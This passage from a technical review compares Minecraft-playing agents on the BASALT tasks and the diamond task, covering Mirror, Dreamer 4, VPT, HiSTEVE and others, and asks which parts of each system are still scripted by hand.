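All the 2022 agents could move around the world, but GoUp still won by scripting the building and the order of the stages. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) reports that fine-tuned VPT could not carry out long-term plans in the waterfall, pen and house tasks because its memory was limited to a short window of recent images.

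In 2023 the organisers turned the contest into a lasting benchmark. Milani and colleagues released the recordings and the judges' answers so that researchers could compare a new agent with 17 existing ones without repeating every comparison. Under their rules, agents must see only the game image, researchers may not modify the environment, and people must judge the final videos.

No published study appears to have had people judge a newer agent on the four BASALT tasks. *MineExplorer* (2026) used a related method. Annotators watched videos of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 playing Minecraft and judged which milestones it reached. But the benchmark used its own tasks, and the annotators rated one agent instead of comparing two.

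### A 2026 test on the four tasks

The best evidence on newer agents comes from Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*. They tested their own agent, Mirror, alongside three entries from 2022 and several later models on the contest's 11 test worlds for each task, and counted successes by fixed criteria instead of asking judges.

Four of the later models, including those from *JARVIS-VLA* (2025) and *OpenHA* (2025), are vision-language-action models, which produce actions from images and an instruction. The KAIROS entry is the team's 2022 agent, which had no scripts.

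| Agent | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, learning actions by practice | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, trained on recorded actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| VPT, cloned on each task | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS (2022) | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four vision-language-action models | 36–45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
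| People | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

On FindCave, the results under the fixed criteria match the 2022 judges' rankings fairly well. The judges also ranked UniTeam first and GoUp second among these entries, well ahead of KAIROS and the cloned baseline.

With only 11 worlds, a 36% success rate means four successes, and a score of zero doesn't prove that an agent never succeeds. An agent that succeeded 20% of the time would still fail in all 11 worlds about 9% of the time (0.8^11). The building results are stronger evidence when combined. Ryu and colleagues tested ten learned agents, including VIPER, a video-based method that failed every task. If each agent had one attempt per world, they made 110 attempts at the pen and 110 at the house, and all failed. GoUp's scripts built a house in 10 of 11 worlds.

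The test is less informative about the qualities that BASALT was designed to measure. The evaluation appendix defines success for FindCave and MakeWaterfall but not for the two building tasks, so it is unclear whether a house in the wrong style would count. A waterfall counted, even if it wasn't beautiful, as long as the agent had poured the water and was facing the waterfall at the end. The 2022 judges had marked GoUp down for its choice of location and its photographs. Ryu and colleagues describe Mirror's waterfalls as diverse and similar to human ones but didn't ask judges to compare them.

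Ryu and colleagues report that GoUp's waterfall script sometimes placed the water and then left the agent frozen underwater. GoUp's house macros didn't have this weakness. Mirror had learned from videos of human play how to get out of the water.

### How Mirror learned to pour water

Mirror consists of two networks. The video planner, which has 14 billion parameters, generates a short video of what a human player would do next. The action model infers which keys and mouse movements would produce that video. It does the same kind of job as VPT's inverse dynamics model, but works from a generated future instead of a recorded one. At each step,

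ô_{t+1} ~ p_planner(o_{t+1} | o_1, …, o_t)

a_t ~ p_action(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, ô_{t+1}),

where ô_{t+1} is the next image in the generated video. The planner always starts from what the agent actually sees, so it can plan a way back after a mistake.

The team trained the planner on 2,916 hours of the contractors' videos, then on the videos of each BASALT task. In the first version in the table, the action model starts out not having learned what any key does in Minecraft. It learns this by repeating the following procedure over five hours of play, or 360,000 steps.

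1. The planner generates a video of the next moments.
2. The action model guesses the actions, and the agent performs them with some random noise added.
3. The training program stores the actions together with the images that followed.
4. The action model trains on these pairs, which are correct examples even if the agent didn't follow the plan.

Suppose the agent stands on a mountain holding the bucket. The planner generates a video in which water pours out, but the action model hasn't learned which button does this. The agent fails, and the planner generates much the same video again. Eventually noise in the agent's actions causes it to press the right mouse button, water appears, and the action model has an example to learn from. An agent acting entirely at random would first have to climb the mountain by chance.

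A cloned agent has to learn both which button to press and when to press it from the single step in which a player pours the water. Mirror learns which button to press from its own practice, which can supply more examples as the agent improves, and needs the recordings only to learn when a person would pour. The version of Mirror trained on the recorded actions succeeded in only one more world on each of FindCave and MakeWaterfall.

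The MakeWaterfall demonstration videos therefore contained enough information for an agent to learn, at least some of the time, to pour water and then face the waterfall.

The experiment only partly supports the view that teams lacked data. VPT had trained on about 24 times as many hours of Minecraft as Mirror's planner, yet its cloned version never succeeded at MakeWaterfall. Mirror's planner is also much larger, began as a general video model from NVIDIA, and works with an action model that trains in the game. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

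More computing power probably helped. Training the planner on the contractors' videos took roughly 4,700 GPU-hours on recent H200s, about 50 times the contest's limit, so a BASALT team couldn't have built Mirror within the rules.

### How Mirror ended its episodes

Pressing Escape isn't visible in the recordings, so Ryu and colleagues trained the planner to generate a grey screen where a player had pressed it. In MakeWaterfall, a handwritten rule then converted a grey screen into an Escape press, unless the agent had moved for less than a second since the start. Obsidian had similarly combined learned timing with a handwritten threshold in 2021.

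The published success rates are weak evidence of how well Mirror learned this timing. In FindCave, the agent succeeded if it entered a cave or ravine, although the original task also required it to end the episode there. In MakeWaterfall, running out of time counted as pressing Escape, so an agent could succeed by pouring the water and looking at it until time ran out.

### Diamond agents with handwritten stages

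The diamond task has an exact goal, so researchers can measure progress without judges. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports the first agent to collect diamonds after learning from rewards alone, without human data.

Baker and colleagues fine-tuned VPT with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. After about 1.3 million practice episodes, it collected diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute attempts. X3's mostly scripted agent had found diamonds in 10% of its runs in 2021. That agent used simpler crafting actions, while VPT had to drag items around menus with a mouse. An untrained network given the same reinforcement learning got almost no reward.

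BASALT teams had no such rewards to practise with, so agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings are a closer comparison. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes one such agent, Dreamer 4. Its world model, a network that predicts how the screen changes after each action, learned from 2,541 hours of contractors' recorded play. The agent then practised inside the world model instead of in the game.

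Dreamer 4 took only the game image as input and acted through ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. In 1,000 one-hour episodes, it obtained each item up to the stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and a diamond 0.7% of the time. A version of VPT fine-tuned by cloning rarely got further than sticks.

People still supplied the stages. Hafner and colleagues defined 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item, and used events logged in the recordings to reward the agent for completing each one. During testing, they guided the agent towards diamonds with a fixed sequence of these tasks.

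Ryu and colleagues used a more elaborate script when they tested Mirror on the diamond task. Their stage planner, a handwritten program separate from the video planner, works backwards from the diamond through the game's recipes to find the first item the agent still needs. It makes the agent gather spare wood before going underground and put down a crafting table when a recipe requires one. When the agent is injured, the stage planner also weakens the current goal's influence so that the agent does what players usually do when hurt, such as fighting or fleeing.

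This program is a state machine that reads the agent's inventory and health directly, which the 2023 BASALT rules would forbid. But it controls much less of the agent's behaviour than KAIROS's did. It changes only the video planner's text prompt and how strongly the planner follows that prompt. The two networks do all the walking, mining and crafting.

Mirror obtained a diamond in 5.5% of 128 episodes with an action model trained on people's recorded actions. That is about seven diamonds, the same number Dreamer 4 found in 1,000 episodes. Ryu and colleagues say that the video planner can handle BASALT tasks lasting three to five minutes without dividing them into stages, but not an hour-long task.

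### Which scripts disappeared first

Under the scarcity view, scripts should disappear first from walking and last from building a whole house, pouring water and ending the episode. Walking fits this well, since even KAIROS's small set of recordings was enough to clone it.

The rarity of some actions is a weaker explanation for the continued need for scripts, because large models have learned several rare actions while construction remains unsolved. Mirror sometimes pours the water at the right time, and Dreamer 4 nearly always crafts a stone pickaxe.

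Scarce footage also didn't always prevent learning. Ryu and colleagues' diamond recordings, divided by stage, included 153 hours of people gathering cobblestone but at most 12.3 hours for any crafting stage. Mirror still crafted a stone pickaxe in 72.7% of episodes, using an action model that had learned only from its own practice. It made an iron pickaxe in 15.6%. Ryu and colleagues partly blame the shortage of footage for its failures at later stages.

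Making a waterfall takes one well-placed click, while making a pen requires closing a fence with animals inside. That difference explains the results better than how rare the actions are, since players click about as often in the pen recordings as in the waterfall ones.

The number of recordings could also explain the results.

| Task | Recorded episodes | Average length | Mirror's success, learning by practice |
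|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 5,466 | 60 seconds | 82% |
| MakeWaterfall | 4,176 | 84 seconds | 36% |
| Animal pen | 2,708 | 119 seconds | 0% |
| House | 778 | 391 seconds | 0% |

Across these four tasks, success falls as the recordings become fewer and longer, so either the shortage of recordings or the length of the task could explain the decline. To test these explanations, researchers could train Mirror on several thousand house recordings and, separately, ask it to build a single wall using its existing training data. Success with more recordings would support the first explanation. If Mirror could build a wall but still couldn't build a house after training on thousands of recordings, the length of the task would be the more likely obstacle.

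People also still write the order of the stages for long tasks. Dreamer 4 and Mirror both trained on thousands of hours of play in which people moved from one stage to the next, but their designers specified the order for the diamond task.

### Language models that choose the next step

Ryu and colleagues expect vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, to replace their handwritten stage planner. Voyager, a 2023 system, had already used a language model in a similar role, to write the programs that controlled the agent. Milani and colleagues point out that Voyager needed to be given complete information about the game, including nearby blocks and items, so it did not have to recognise them from images.

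*VoyagerVision* (2025) adds images to this approach and tests it on five structures: a pole, a wall, stairs, a portal and a pyramid. The system made ten attempts at each, half of them in a completely flat world. It failed to adapt to the environments and didn't make the necessary changes to its approach after repeated failures. A program that a language model can't correct has the same weakness as KAIROS's recorded fence.

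In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), agents receive screenshots and act through a programmable interface, with separate keyboard and mouse control for menus. The benchmark disables a tool that would find routes for them automatically. Navigation was the part that KAIROS and GoUp learned from human play, but an agent with access to the game's internal functions can use ordinary software for it.

*HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to BASALT's conditions. Its agent sees only the game image and acts through the ordinary keyboard and mouse controls. It has three main learned parts.

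- A vision-language model chooses the next subtask.
- A vision-language-action model carries it out.
- A completion detector estimates whether the subtask is finished.

The completion detector does the same job as KAIROS's state classifier, but it uses several recent images rather than one, along with the instruction and information from inside the acting network. When it classifies a subtask as probably finished, the system checks the result and then moves on, retries or replans. Tang and colleagues found the detector more accurate than general-purpose vision-language models prompted to make the same judgement. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) also addresses when an agent should switch subtasks, using only the game image.

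Nobody tested a version of KAIROS's agent with a timer in place of the classifier, but one of HiSTEVE's experiments is similar. Tang and colleagues kept the acting network unchanged and compared the full system with one that moved on after a fixed time. The full system reached more than twice as many goals. It also had a memory and could recover from failures, so the improvement can't all be credited to the detector. Even with a large pretrained network choosing the actions, the structure around it made a large difference.

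HiSTEVE can craft an iron pickaxe from scratch. On OpenHA's benchmark of more than 800 tasks, its average success rate was 37.4%, only 0.6 percentage points above that of the next-best agent in the comparison.

### A removed script or a new author

The table shows which parts of the main systems people still wrote by hand. Mirror's BASALT results are from the version that learned its actions by practice.

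| System and task | Training | Result | Input during play | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, cloned for BASALT | About 70,000 hours of online video, then each task's recordings | 27% on FindCave, 0% on the rest | Images | No stages or building routines |
| VPT with rewards, diamond pickaxe | Online video, then 1.3 million practice episodes | Diamonds in almost 20% of episodes | Images | A reward for each item |
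| Dreamer 4, diamond | 2,541 hours of recorded play | Diamonds in 0.7% | Images | Tasks, rewards and the order of stages |
| Mirror, BASALT | 2,916 hours of video, each task's videos and 5 hours of practice | 82% on FindCave, 36% on MakeWaterfall, 0% on the rest | Images | A rule for ending the episode |
| Mirror, diamond | About 3,000 hours of recorded play | Diamonds in 5.5% | Images, inventory, health and whether a menu is open | The stage planner |
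| HiSTEVE, OpenHA tasks | Minecraft knowledge, recorded play and practice with rewards | 37.4% on average | Images | Types of subtask and their conditions |

HiSTEVE's vision-language model chooses each subtask during play instead of following a fixed sequence. But the system's design still restricts the model to a set of subtask types and specifies, for each type, when the agent can use it, what completion and failure look like, and how long the agent may try.

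A language model that wrote the whole state machine from an English task description would come much closer to what BASALT's organisers wanted. The designer would only have to describe the task, which counts as human feedback in the organisers' sense. Nobody would have to decide in advance that "inside cave" ends the episode. The model could also write a different program for each new request, whereas KAIROS's designers would have to do more engineering each time.

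The agent would still follow a script, though, and the knowledge in it would still come from people, because a language model learns about Minecraft largely from what players have written. By Brooks's accounting, the work has moved from the contest team to those writers. This matters when judging whether an agent learned the task from demonstrations, because such an agent might not have used any.

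For the organisers' aim, it matters more whether somebody has to write new code or conditions for each new task. A good test would be to give a system the English description of BuildVillageHouse and place it in a type of village that its designers hadn't prepared for. If the agent looked around and chose suitable materials, the language model would have replaced the programmer for that task. If the designers first had to add a subtask for that style of house, they would still be writing part of the script.
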